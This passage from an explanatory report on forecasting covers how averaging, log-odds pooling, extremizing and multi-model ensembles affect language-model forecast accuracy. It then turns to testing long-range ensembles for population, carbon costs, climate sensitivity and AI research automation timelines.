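| 10 | 0.1140 | 90% |
| 50 | 0.1136 | 98% |
| Endless | 0.1135 | 100% |

Using the other baseline, 0.1199, raises *V* to 0.0066 but lowers the limit only to 0.1133. The limit is therefore fairly firm, although the variance estimate is rough. The score remaining at the limit comes partly from the real unpredictability of the events and partly from error that all the runs share, and these scores cannot separate the two.

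On the prediction-market questions, Alur and colleagues drew samples of various sizes from 50 runs per question. The Brier score fell sharply between one run and five but only modestly between five and fifteen, as the formula implies. They settled on ten runs. Fewer may be preferable given the cost. Murphy's five runs on each of 400 questions cost about 250 dollars, or 12 cents a run, and going from five runs to ten would add only a tenth of the possible gain.

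Averaging may help even less when the forecaster is better organized. Murphy's system keeps a written summary of the evidence for and against the event, along with a current probability, and updates both after every search. On prediction-market questions, this reduced the average standard deviation between runs of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from 9.4 percentage points to 3.0 and made the forecasts more accurate. With a standard deviation of 3 points, *V* is only about 0.001. Keeping the less stable version because its runs are more diverse would increase the gain from averaging but produce a worse forecast.

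### Picking a run or searching again

Asking a model to pick the best of the ten runs gives up the benefit of averaging, because the chosen run keeps its own random error. The choice would have to be very good to make up for this. In the Bridgewater test, the model's pick was among the three best runs 29.7% of the time, about as often as a random pick would be, although it mostly avoided the worst runs. A model that wrote its own combined forecast from the ten did better than a single run but worse than the mean. Alur and colleagues found from its reasoning that it gave too much weight to outliers.

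The supervisor that searched again reached 0.1125, slightly below the limit of 0.1135 for averaging. It can go below that limit because its searches add information, such as how often similar events have happened when the runs disagree about that. In the WorldAtlas case, a search on how the site makes its maps might have led to a better forecast than any average of the five runs.

Others have had mixed results with this design. A similar supervisor that Murphy tried did worse than the plain mean in preliminary tests on ForecastBench. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, instead trained a small model for the job. For each question, the model receives the forecasts and reasoning for several related questions, such as whether a candidate will win by at least 1% and by at least 5%. It revises the forecasts together so that they fit the rules of probability.

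The underlying forecaster used GPT-5.1 with web search and scored 0.1517 on questions released between May and July 2026. Averaging ten runs improved this score by 6.6%, which implies a limit of about 7.3% with unlimited runs. The trained supervisor improved it by 9.3%, but by only 2.7% without the written reasoning, so most of the benefit came from the arguments behind the probabilities. A language model without the supervisor's training made the score 4% worse.

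### Averaging in log-odds

The arithmetic mean of probabilities is the linear pool of the previous section. A common alternative averages the *log-odds*, the logarithm of the probability of the event divided by the probability that it does not happen:

$$\log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}$$

The arithmetic mean and the log-odds mean differ most when some runs give extreme answers. Suppose four runs answer 95% and the fifth fails, so the software records 50%. The arithmetic mean is 86%, while the log-odds mean is 91%, because the 50% answer, which has a log-odds of zero, lowers it less. But if four runs answer 60% and one overconfident run answers 99.9%, that run raises the arithmetic mean to only 68% but the log-odds mean to 85%. Murphy limits submitted answers to between 2% and 98%, which would reduce the second log-odds mean to 75%.

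Murphy found that accuracy rose with the number of runs and that averaging their log-odds improved it slightly further. The arithmetic mean of the forecasts never has a worse Brier score than the runs' average Brier score, but this is not guaranteed for log-odds averaging. Murphy also tested a rule that moved the forecast towards 50% when the runs disagreed, but tuning on past questions set this adjustment to zero, so disagreement between runs was not a useful reason for extra caution.

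### Pushing the average away from 50%

Forecasters often move an average closer to 0% or 100%, which they call *extremizing*. *Platt scaling* does this with two constants:

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a\,\log\frac{p}{1-p} + b$$

If *a* is above 1 and *b* is zero, every probability moves away from 50%. The AIA Forecaster uses *a* = √3, about 1.73, a value from earlier theoretical work. The Brier score is a squared error, so the change helps only if the event's real frequency is closer to the new probability than to the old one.

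| Average forecast | After scaling with *a* = √3 | The change helps if such events happen more often than |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 67% | 63% |
| 80% | 92% | 86% |
| 95% | 99.4% | 97% |

*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) traces the two main arguments for extremizing to work on human forecasters. One is that errors near the ends of the scale pull the average towards the middle. For example, a forecast that should be 98% can be far too low but at most two points too high.

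The other argument for extremizing is that each forecaster may hold only part of the evidence. Suppose two forecasters start from 50%, and each finds a different, independent clue that makes the event four times as likely as not. Each answers 80%. Someone with both clues would multiply the odds to get 16 to 1 and answer 94%, so the average of 80% is too cautious. But if both found the same clue, 80% is correct and shouldn't be extremized. Repeated runs of one model share their training and often find the same articles, so this argument is weaker for them than for a crowd of people.

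Alur and colleagues give a reason specific to language models, which are often too cautious in a single run. In one example, a model was asked whether a swimming record that had stood for 14 years would survive another month. It calculated a chance above 99% that the record would survive any one week, but answered 97% to allow for unknowns. The researchers suspect this caution comes from training on human feedback.

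In their tests, scaling the forecasts improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, a larger improvement than averaging ten runs had given. Choosing the constants on the benchmark itself gave 0.1071. Constants fitted to an older set of questions gave 0.1104, so almost half the gain disappeared. The score of 0.1076 is also the published result for the full system with the supervisor, so it is unclear how much the supervisor adds once the forecasts are scaled.

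Correcting for excessive caution has not reliably improved forecasts from newer models. Platt scaling made Yuan and colleagues' GPT-5.1 forecasts 1.7% worse. Murphy found no clear overall benefit for Gemini 3.1 Pro, although an earlier test with Kimi K2.5 had shown small gains. Excessive caution seems to depend on the model and prompt, so the forecaster has to check for it on past questions before correcting it.

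When the runs share an error, extremizing makes it worse. In the WorldAtlas example, it would have raised the mean forecast from 57% to 62% and the squared error from 0.32 to 0.38. The harm is greater when the model is overconfident. Tao, Li and Fan (2026) found in *ForecastGym* that events Claude Sonnet 5 forecast at about 5% happened 38% of the time. Extremizing would have lowered those forecasts to 0.6% and added about 0.03 to their average Brier score. Agreement among the runs doesn't rule out a shared error, because a shared error also makes the runs agree.

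### More runs or other models

Using several models can remove errors that repeated runs of one model share, if the models make different errors. Aitchison and colleagues, at the forecasting company Mantic, tested this on 113 questions from a 2025 tournament. They had three runs from each of five models and scored every allowed combination of five runs. The best combination had two runs of a model trained for forecasting and one each of Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

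Aitchison and colleagues found that removing Grok 4 from their team of models lowered the team's score the most, although Grok 4 was only third in individual accuracy. The drop was about 1.7 points on a scale where a constant 50% forecast scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were nearly interchangeable. The study allowed at most three runs per model, so it did not test a team of five runs from one model, but its separate test of continuous weights also favoured a mixture of models. The exact makeup of the best team is less certain, because the team was chosen and scored on the same 113 questions.

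ForecastGym gave a less favourable result. Tao and colleagues recorded what four search services returned for 150 open prediction-market questions, then gave four models the same recorded evidence. The mean of the four models' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.219, slightly worse than the best model's 0.217. The median scored 0.215 and the market price 0.176. Averaging still had some value, because the four models scored 0.225 on average and nobody could be sure beforehand which would be best.

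A likely reason is that all four models read the same articles. Where their forecasts were much worse than the market's, missing public information accounted for nearly three times as much of the gap as misreading. Switching the search service changed one model's score by up to 0.043, while the four models' scores differed by only 0.027. Giving runs different search services may therefore add more useful variety than changing the model, although ForecastGym did not test averaging forecasts across services. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) offers similar evidence from two experiments. In one, discussion improved forecasts in groups of different models but not in groups of one model. In the other, giving each agent different evidence kept the agents from copying one another.

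Peng and colleagues found that combining more than two language-model forecasters did not consistently improve on combining two. They used 70 forecasters, divided into 16 groups. In 11 groups, at least one weighted average of two weaker forecasters matched or beat the strongest forecaster. Each group had about 70 such pairs, so a pair picked at random would presumably do less well.

Training a model can improve its forecasts more than averaging its answers does. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained an open model on questions about past news. They then sampled five answers to each of 965 new questions. The main test scored each answer separately, and the median of the five was used only as a check. Training on the Brier score improved the result by 11%, from 0.1861 to 0.1648. As in the epidemic hubs, the median has the drawback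 of ignoring how far an outlying answer is from the rest. In the WorldAtlas example, it would have been the same whether the sceptical run had ended at 28% or 1%.

### Longer horizons

There is little evidence on whether averaging helps more at longer lead times. Turtel and colleagues used questions that resolved within 7 to 90 days, and the questions in ForecastGym resolved within 14 days. The gains reported above are pooled across questions with different lead times, so they don't show whether *V* grows with the horizon.

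Results from ForecastGym suggest that averaging helps more at longer lead times. Its four models disagreed more a week or more before the event than in the last days, so averaging removed more of the typical model's error. Yet the Brier score of their mean hardly changed as the event approached. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on prediction-market events at successive dates. With access to dated news, the models' average Brier score improved from 0.670 in the first third of an event's life to 0.606 in the last, on a scale that adds up the errors over all possible answers. This improvement measures the value of newer evidence, not how much repeated runs would have helped at each date.

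Runs may well disagree more about events years away, which would increase the gain from averaging. But the model also lacks more of the relevant information about those events, and averaging can't correct for information that every run lacks. If the variance between runs doubled to 0.009 and the Brier score of a single run rose to 0.22, averaging any number of runs would still lower that score by only about 4%.

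Long hindcasts are especially difficult with language models. A fair test of a five-year forecast needs a model whose training data ended at least five years ago, and such a model would be far weaker than current ones. Murphy mentions Talkie, a model trained only on text up to 1930, but considers it too small to forecast reliably. Searches must also exclude later information. When Tao and colleagues repeated their searches after the events, with date filters on, one service's results virtually revealed the outcome for 92% of the questions tested. Forecasts based on those results scored 0.080, compared with 0.224 for forecasts based on the evidence recorded beforehand. Averaging doesn't remove the effect of such a leak, because even one run that finds the answer improves the mean.

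ForecastBench will eventually allow a cleaner test. Some of its questions cover the same quantity at up to eight dates, from one week to ten years ahead. When Murphy scored the questions issued in October 2025, only the dates up to 90 days ahead had passed, and the last date is in 2035.

A method closer to a path ensemble would have the model generate many possible futures, event by event, and count how often the outcome occurs. The AIA Forecaster and the other systems above instead prompt the model for a probability directly. The agents in *Forecast-Dojo* can write and run simulation code, but they still submit their own probability.

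A language model's direct answers to related questions often contradict each other, and averaging ten runs removed only about half of the contradictions that Yuan and colleagues measured. Counting how often each event occurs in a single set of written futures would prevent these contradictions, because every future in which a candidate wins by at least 5% is also one in which the candidate wins by at least 1%. Forecasters could also use the futures to answer questions about the order and timing of events.

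Estimating a probability by counting sampled futures introduces sampling error. As with the shop's loan, estimating a 14% chance precisely would take over a thousand futures, while a single run can output 14% directly. The frequencies would also measure how often the model writes about an event, which may differ from how often such events happen. Checking whether the two agree would require comparing the frequencies with real outcomes.

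## Forecasting decades ahead, where outcomes cannot yet be checked

Nobody can score a forecast of the world's population in 2100 until 2100. Forecasters of population, economic growth, climate and advanced AI therefore test their ensembles indirectly. They forecast recent decades from older data, vary the assumptions, compare rival models and check the first few years of a forecast against what happened. These checks have exposed large errors, but a model that passes them can still be far off decades ahead.

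All four ensembles in this section draw parameter values once per path, as in the earlier drift example. Most then add noise, such as random changes in birth rates.

### The United Nations' population projections

Until 2014 the United Nations showed the uncertainty in its population projections with high and low variants, in which women everywhere had half a child more or fewer than in the main projection. It gave these variants no probabilities. It then adopted a Bayesian model that Adrian Raftery, Leontine Alkema and colleagues had developed with UN demographers.

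The model projects each country's total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates. While fertility is falling from a high level, the expected drop in each period depends on the current rate. It is small at first, largest in the middle of the decline and small again near the end. A few parameters set the size and timing of the decline in each country. Once the decline is over, fertility *f* varies around a long-run level μ, under a rule of the same form as the shop's sales rule:

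$$f_{t+1} = \mu + \rho\,(f_t-\mu) + \text{noise}$$

Few countries have records long enough to estimate their parameters from their own data alone. The model therefore treats each country's parameters as draws from a worldwide distribution, which it estimates from all countries together. A country where fertility has barely begun to fall gets a wide range of possible declines, based mostly on countries where fertility has fallen further. The model treats life expectancy similarly, with an expected gain that depends on the current level.

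For each path, the computer draws one set of parameters that fits the data, keeps it fixed until 2100 and adds new shocks in every period. It then projects the population forward by age group, adding births and migrants and subtracting deaths. The UN runs several thousand paths of fertility and life expectancy and uses their medians for its main projection.

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) is the latest edition, the twenty-eighth since 1951. In its main projection, the world's population rises from 8.2 billion to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then falls slightly to 10.2 billion by the end of the century, according to Dawn's *World population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2080s, United Nations says* (2024).

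Raftery and colleagues tested the method in 2012 by fitting it to data from 1950 to 1990 and forecasting 1990 to 2010. They judged it reasonably accurate and well calibrated. This is good evidence for forecasts of single countries twenty years ahead, but weaker for the world total in 2100. Suppose 200 countries of equal size each have a forecast error with a standard deviation of 10%. If the errors are independent, the error in the world total has a standard deviation of 0.7%. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.2, that standard deviation rises to 4.5%. In both cases, the same share of countries would, on average, fall within their forecast intervals.

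Successive editions provide another check. The UN now puts the chance that the population will peak this century at about 80%, compared with around 30% a decade earlier, according to AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak*. If a forecast is calibrated, events given 80% should happen 80% of the time, so a forecast that starts at 30% can reach 80% in at most 0.30/0.80 = 37.5% of cases. This change also took only about a tenth of the time to 2100. It doesn't prove that the old ensemble was too narrow, but the UN could measure how surprising the change was by counting how many of the old paths had a first decade like the real one.

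### Projections to 2300 for the social cost of carbon

Governments use the social cost of carbon, the damage from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide, when they set climate rules. Some of the gas stays in the air for centuries, so estimating the damage requires projections of population, income and emissions far beyond 2100. The National Academies' *Valuing Climate Damages* (2017) recommended making statistical projections from past data and adding expert judgment, on the grounds that social systems are more malleable than physical ones.

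Resources for the Future (RFF), a research institute in Washington, led a team that followed this advice. Rennert, Prest and colleagues (2021) describe the method, and RFF (2022) published 10,000 draws from it, each with its own population, income and emissions up to 2300.

Rennert (2021) extended the UN's method for projecting population with improvements from a panel of ten demographers. Its median peaks at about 11 billion in the middle of the next century and falls to about 7.5 billion in 2300, with a 95% range of 2.3 to 25.8 billion. A lasting difference of roughly a quarter of a child per woman is enough to get from the median to either end of that range. There are about nine generations until 2300, and making each one 15% larger multiplies the population by 3.5. No existing record can show where fertility will settle in the 2200s, so the demographers' judgment largely determines the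 width of the range.

For income, the team started with an econometric model of growth in many countries. Over 280 years, such a model can produce absurd paths, since growth of 4% a year would make people almost 59,000 times richer. The team removed extreme values and then constrained the paths with a survey of experts on economic growth. One way to apply such a constraint is to weight the paths. If 20% of them exceed a growth rate that the experts give a 5% chance of being exceeded, each of those paths gets a quarter of its original weight and the others get slightly more. This matches the chance of very high growth to the experts' estimate without changing the ups and downs the model generated along each path.

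A separate survey asked experts about future emissions of carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide, including the effect of policies that governments have not yet adopted. The projections therefore put probabilities on climate policy, which climate archives leave as separate scenarios. The appendix, *The Social Cost of Carbon*, describes how the team scored the experts and combined their forecasts. In this kind of survey, experts also give ranges for quantities that the organizers can look up, which reveals who is overconfident. The appendix also considers whether differences in the experts' scores could be due to chance. This scoring is one of the few tests available for forecasts this far ahead, but experts who judge recent statistics well may not forecast the year 2300 well.

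To estimate the social cost of carbon, the computer runs each draw twice. The first run takes one path of population, income and emissions, draws parameters for the climate and for the damage that warming causes, and calculates the damage in every year. The second run adds a small amount of carbon dioxide and keeps everything else the same. The estimate for that draw is the difference in damage, converted to present value and divided by the extra tons. In 2022 the team published an average of 185 dollars a ton over 10,000 draws, with 90% of the estimates between 44 and 413 dollars.

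The conversion to present value has to use each path's own economic growth. The discount rate rises with growth because people who will be much richer need compensation less. At a rate of 0.2% plus 1.24 times the growth rate, 1,000 dollars of damage a century from now is worth 237 dollars today if income grows by 1% a year, and 69 dollars if it grows by 2%. The average of these two values is 153 dollars, but using the average growth rate of 1.5% would give 127 dollars.

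Climate researchers commonly use the five Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, which are storylines without probabilities. Rennert reports that the median population in the RFF projections is closest to the middle pathway, and that the projected range is much narrower than the spread of the pathways until 2200. The pathways were meant to span very different worlds, so this difference doesn't show that the RFF range is too narrow. But someone who relied only on the 10,000 RFF draws would give almost no weight to futures that other researchers consider worth planning for.

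### Climate models with altered parameters

Climate models represent clouds with simplified formulas whose parameters nobody can measure directly. In a perturbed-parameter ensemble, researchers run one model many times with different plausible values for these parameters. Climateprediction.net, started by researchers in Oxford, did thousands of these runs on volunteers' home computers.

David Stainforth and colleagues published the first results in 2005, from more than 2,000 different simulations with a Met Office model. They varied six parameters for clouds and rain, giving each a low, standard or high value, and also varied the starting state. Each simulation included 15 years with normal carbon dioxide and 15 years with twice as much. From these they estimated each version's *climate sensitivity*, the eventual warming after carbon dioxide doubles. The estimates ranged from less than 2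 °C to more than 11 °C.

The share of runs at each sensitivity is not a probability, because it depends on which values the researchers chose to try. Dave Frame and colleagues showed in 2005 how much that choice matters. To a good approximation, the sensitivity is 3.7/λ, where λ measures how strongly the planet sheds extra heat as it warms. Suppose we know only that λ is between 0.4 and 2, which puts the sensitivity between 1.9 and 9.3 °C. We could treat all values of λ in its range as equally likely, or all values of the sensitivity in its range. These two seemingly neutral choices give very different chances of a sensitivity above 4.5 °C.

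| Evidence | Every λ equally likely at first | Every sensitivity equally likely at first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 64% |
| An observation of λ = 1.2, with a standard error of 0.3 | 10% | 26% |
| The same observation, with a standard error of 0.1 | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |

When an observation is rough, the answer depends on the assumed starting distribution, but a precise observation makes that assumption almost irrelevant. Forecasters can check for this dependence by repeating the calculation with another reasonable starting distribution. If the answer changes a lot, it comes largely from the assumption.

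Observations of the present climate narrowed the range. Claudio Piani and colleagues (2005) used the climateprediction.net runs to relate features of today's climate to sensitivity, then applied those relationships to real observations. Their 90% range was 2.2 to 6.8 °C. James Murphy and colleagues at the Met Office (2004) had varied 29 parameters across 53 versions of a similar model and weighted the versions by their fit to observations, which gave 2.4 to 5.4 °C. The upper limit therefore still depended on the statistical method and the choice of parameters.

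Comparing each path with past warming tests only its early part. Daniel Rowlands and colleagues (2012) used a later climateprediction.net ensemble with thousands of model versions, and kept those that reproduced the temperature changes of the previous fifty years. Under a mid-range emissions scenario, these versions warmed by 1.4 to 3 °C by 2050 relative to 1961–1990, a spread of about a factor of two despite their fit to past temperatures. The upper end was higher than in the usual collections of models from different centres.

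Even this wide range leaves out uncertainty from anything the altered parameters can't change, such as the grid and the form of the equations. Benjamin Sanderson (2011) altered comparable parameters in an American climate model and found a much narrower range of sensitivities. The width of a perturbed-parameter ensemble therefore depends partly on the model used.

### Simulated dates for automated AI research

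The AI Futures Project, a research group, became known in April 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The group's simulations estimate when that might happen. They sample the parameters but add no noise along the path, so each set of parameters leads to one date.

The original simulation extended a trend measured by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a given success rate. The simulation started from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success. The quantities it sampled included the horizon's doubling time and the horizon needed for a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the coding work of an AI company far faster and more cheaply than the company's engineers. The doubling time was constant in about 45% of the paths and shrank by 10%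 with every doubling in another 45%. AI assistance then sped up progress in every path.

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the code. titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) derives the equation behind the shrinking doubling times. If the first doubling takes *T*₀ and each one is shorter than the last by a fraction α, the horizon after time *t* is

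$$H(t) = H_0\left(1-\frac{\alpha t}{T_0}\right)^{\ln 2/\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

When *t* reaches *T*₀/α, the term in brackets falls to zero and the horizon becomes infinite. With the original values, *T*₀ = 4.5 months and α = 0.1, this happens after 45 months. That limit does not depend on the starting horizon or the required horizon. The table leaves out the speed-up from AI assistance. It counts 1.5 months of work as 250 hours and ten years as 20,000 hours.

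| Starting horizon | Required horizon | Arrival if each doubling is 10% shorter | Arrival if the doubling time is constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 29 months | 45 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 37 months | 73 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 months | 45 months | 206 months |

Two of the project's forecasters disagreed by a factor of 80 about the required horizon, but because the model assumed shrinking doubling times, this changed the date by only eight months. The original model did not sample α or the starting horizon, so its wide spread of dates hid the assumption that most affected those dates. With α at 5% instead of 10%, the limit would have been 90 months.

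The data did not determine the shape of the curve. titotal fitted the 11 available points with this equation and with another curve that also grows faster than an exponential. Both had three adjustable parameters and fitted about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

Another fault was that the model, when run backwards, implied that AI research was about two thirds faster in early 2025 than in 2022. One of the forecasters had estimated a gain of only 3% to 30% from AI assistance. titotal also found that the group's second, more complicated method never used the curve it had fitted to a research benchmark, and that the forecasters had entered their own dates for that step. They had listed those dates in a table, as titotal later acknowledged, but a reader could easily have thought they came from the fit.

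### The authors' reply

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts that many curves fit the data and that a bug in the code had made one median nine months too early. The corrections, which also covered problems found by another critic and by the group itself, moved Eli Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. Fixing the bug also made the backward run look much better.

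The group held its position on the shape of the curve and said it should have given more weight to faster-than-exponential growth. An AI that outperforms humans on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon by METR's definition, so the curve must eventually rise faster than an exponential. The group also argues that long tasks depend on general skills such as planning and correcting mistakes, so extending the horizon from 1,000 years to 2,000 should be easier than extending it from one minute to two.

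The reply to the nanosecond example is that the doubling time depends on the level of ability, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. With that adjustment, starting from 15 nanoseconds would delay arrival by about 160 years instead of 15 months, so the example does not refute the curve. The main difficulty remains, because knowing that the horizon becomes infinite at some point does not tell us when the curve starts to steepen, or by how much. Lifland estimated from his own experience of coding that each doubling is about 7% easier than the last for tasks of hours to weeks, and about 30% easier for tasks of weeks to years.

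### A larger model and a smaller rival

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the original in December 2025. It measures progress in *effective compute*, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software. The first doubling of the time horizon requires an amount τ of progress, the next requires *d*τ, then *d*²τ, and so on, so *n* doublings require

$$\tau\,\frac{1-d^{\,n}}{1-d}$$

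With *d* = 0.92, Lifland's median, 30 doublings require 11.5τ. With *d* = 1, which means exponential growth, they require 30τ.

In the simulation, AI first automates coding, then improves at choosing research directions until it matches the best human researcher, and finally improves itself without human researchers. Computing power, staff and the supply of computers for experiments limit the pace throughout. With median parameters, the superhuman coder arrives in December 2031, about five years later than in the comparable version of the old model. About two of those years come from a smaller effect of early AI assistance, and one each from new parameter estimates, slower growth in computing and staff, and limits on experiments. The group says these improvements to the model changed its views more than new evidence did.

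One parameter still had great influence. A researcher at METR counted 33 parameters in the new model and found that *d* alone could move the date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) therefore drops the time horizon and uses eight parameters:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta}\, S^{1-\beta}, \qquad f = \frac{1}{1+(E/CS)^{v}}$$

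Here *S* is software efficiency, *L* human labour, *C* computing power and *f* the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining share, 1 − *f*, so automating half the tasks doubles the labour on each remaining task. *E* is the effective compute at which half the tasks are automated, and *v* sets how quickly automation rises after that. The exponents α and ζ are the returns to labour and computing power, and β measures how much harder further improvements become.

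The date can be estimated roughly by holding growth constant at the rates assumed for early 2026. Software efficiency then grows fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold. At the midpoints of METR's ranges, automation starts at 37.5% and 1/*v* is 2.85, so automation reaches 99% in 5.7 years, or late 2031. Across the two ranges, the date varies from 2028 to 2035. The full simulation, in which automation speeds up research but growth in computing power slows after 2029, gives a median date of 2032.

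The agreement between the two models is encouraging, because the smaller one has no accelerating time horizon. But it borrows much of the larger model's structure, and its ranges are educated guesses taken partly from other timeline models. The automation of research dominates the forecast, and METR adds that a test on past data is probably not feasible because AI automated very little research before 2025.

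### The latest distribution and its first test

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives the newest distribution with published percentiles. It forecasts the date of the *automated coder* milestone, when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, and they draw on the authors' judgment as well as the simulations.

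| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three authors use the same model, but their 90% dates differ by 40 years because they enter different parameter distributions and make different adjustments. The update also estimates the required progress in three ways, from time horizons, from how much AI speeds up engineers, and from AI companies' revenue. All three gave similar dates, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. But the three estimates feed into the same model, so comparing them can't reveal an error in the rest of it.

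A long-range forecast can be tested against early events long before its final date. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, a figure later revised to about 75%. Older models have instead underestimated the pace of progress. Tom Davidson's 2023 model put human-level AI in the early 2040s, but computing power and software then improved faster than he had assumed. With updated inputs, the same model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

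The August distribution faced a harder test within three months. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive of the three, the probability of a speed-up that large by November 2026 had been less than 4%.

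The group then kept only the simulated paths that matched the new estimate. In those paths, the median date for an AI that can replace all human researchers was February 2027. The dates were later when the paths also had to match the estimated speed-up of 1.2 times in May. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. After weighing these results, every author expected such an AI to arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

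This filtering treats an uncertain estimate as exact. Suppose 4% of the paths had a speed-up near 1.7 and the rest had one near 1.2. If METR's finding is five times as likely in the fast case, the fast paths should get 17% of the weight, but filtering gives them all of it. The 17% figure assumes that the original 4% was right, and a model whose forecast has just missed badly may deserve less trust. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the miss in both the parameters and the structure, but reached no firm conclusion. Until they find it, the surviving paths may match the present for the wrong reason. The simpler extrapolations are a useful comparison, although several rely on the same estimates from METR and Anthropic.

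### Why ten thousand paths can be too narrow

In 2019 the UN projected a population of 10.9 billion for 2100, with a 95% range of 9.4 to 12.7 billion, or a standard deviation of about 0.84 billion. Ten thousand paths drawn from that distribution would determine its mean to within about 8 million people. Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Population in 2100 Could be 2 Billion Below UN Projections* reports that in 2020 the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) projected 2 billion fewer people than the UN. IHME modelled fertility as a result of women's education and access to contraception, and expected it to stay lower than the UN did. Its central projection, 8.8 billion, was outside the UN's 95% range.

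Forecasters can test their range against a rival forecast by treating the rival's paths as possible outcomes. IHME's 95% range was 6.8 to 11.8 billion. If IHME's distribution were correct, the UN's 95% range would contain the outcome only about a third of the time. If the UN's distribution were correct, IHME's range would contain the outcome about 86% of the time. Pooling the two with equal weights gives a standard deviation of 1.5 billion, almost 80% more than the UN's. The test is informative even if both distributions are wrong, because a forecaster whose range excludes most of a credible rival's outcomes needs a strong argument that the excluded outcomes are impossible.

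The same test can go wrong if the rival models share an assumption, or if a forecaster includes a poor model merely to widen the range. It works best when the models have different mechanisms and have all passed the same check on held-back data. Forecasters with only one model can at least sample the form of the equation as well as its parameters, as the AI Futures Project did when it divided its paths between curves. The weights for the curves are then assumptions that others can see and change.

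Forecasters usually add by hand the uncertainty that no available model represents. In December 2025 Lifland moved his median for the automated coder from the simulation's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown faults in the model and a possible shortage of data. He also moved his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. The size of such an adjustment is a matter of judgment, but past revisions give some guidance. Corrections after titotal's critique had moved one median by more than two years, and the new model then moved it further, so a forecaster who had allowed for no model error would have been far too confident.
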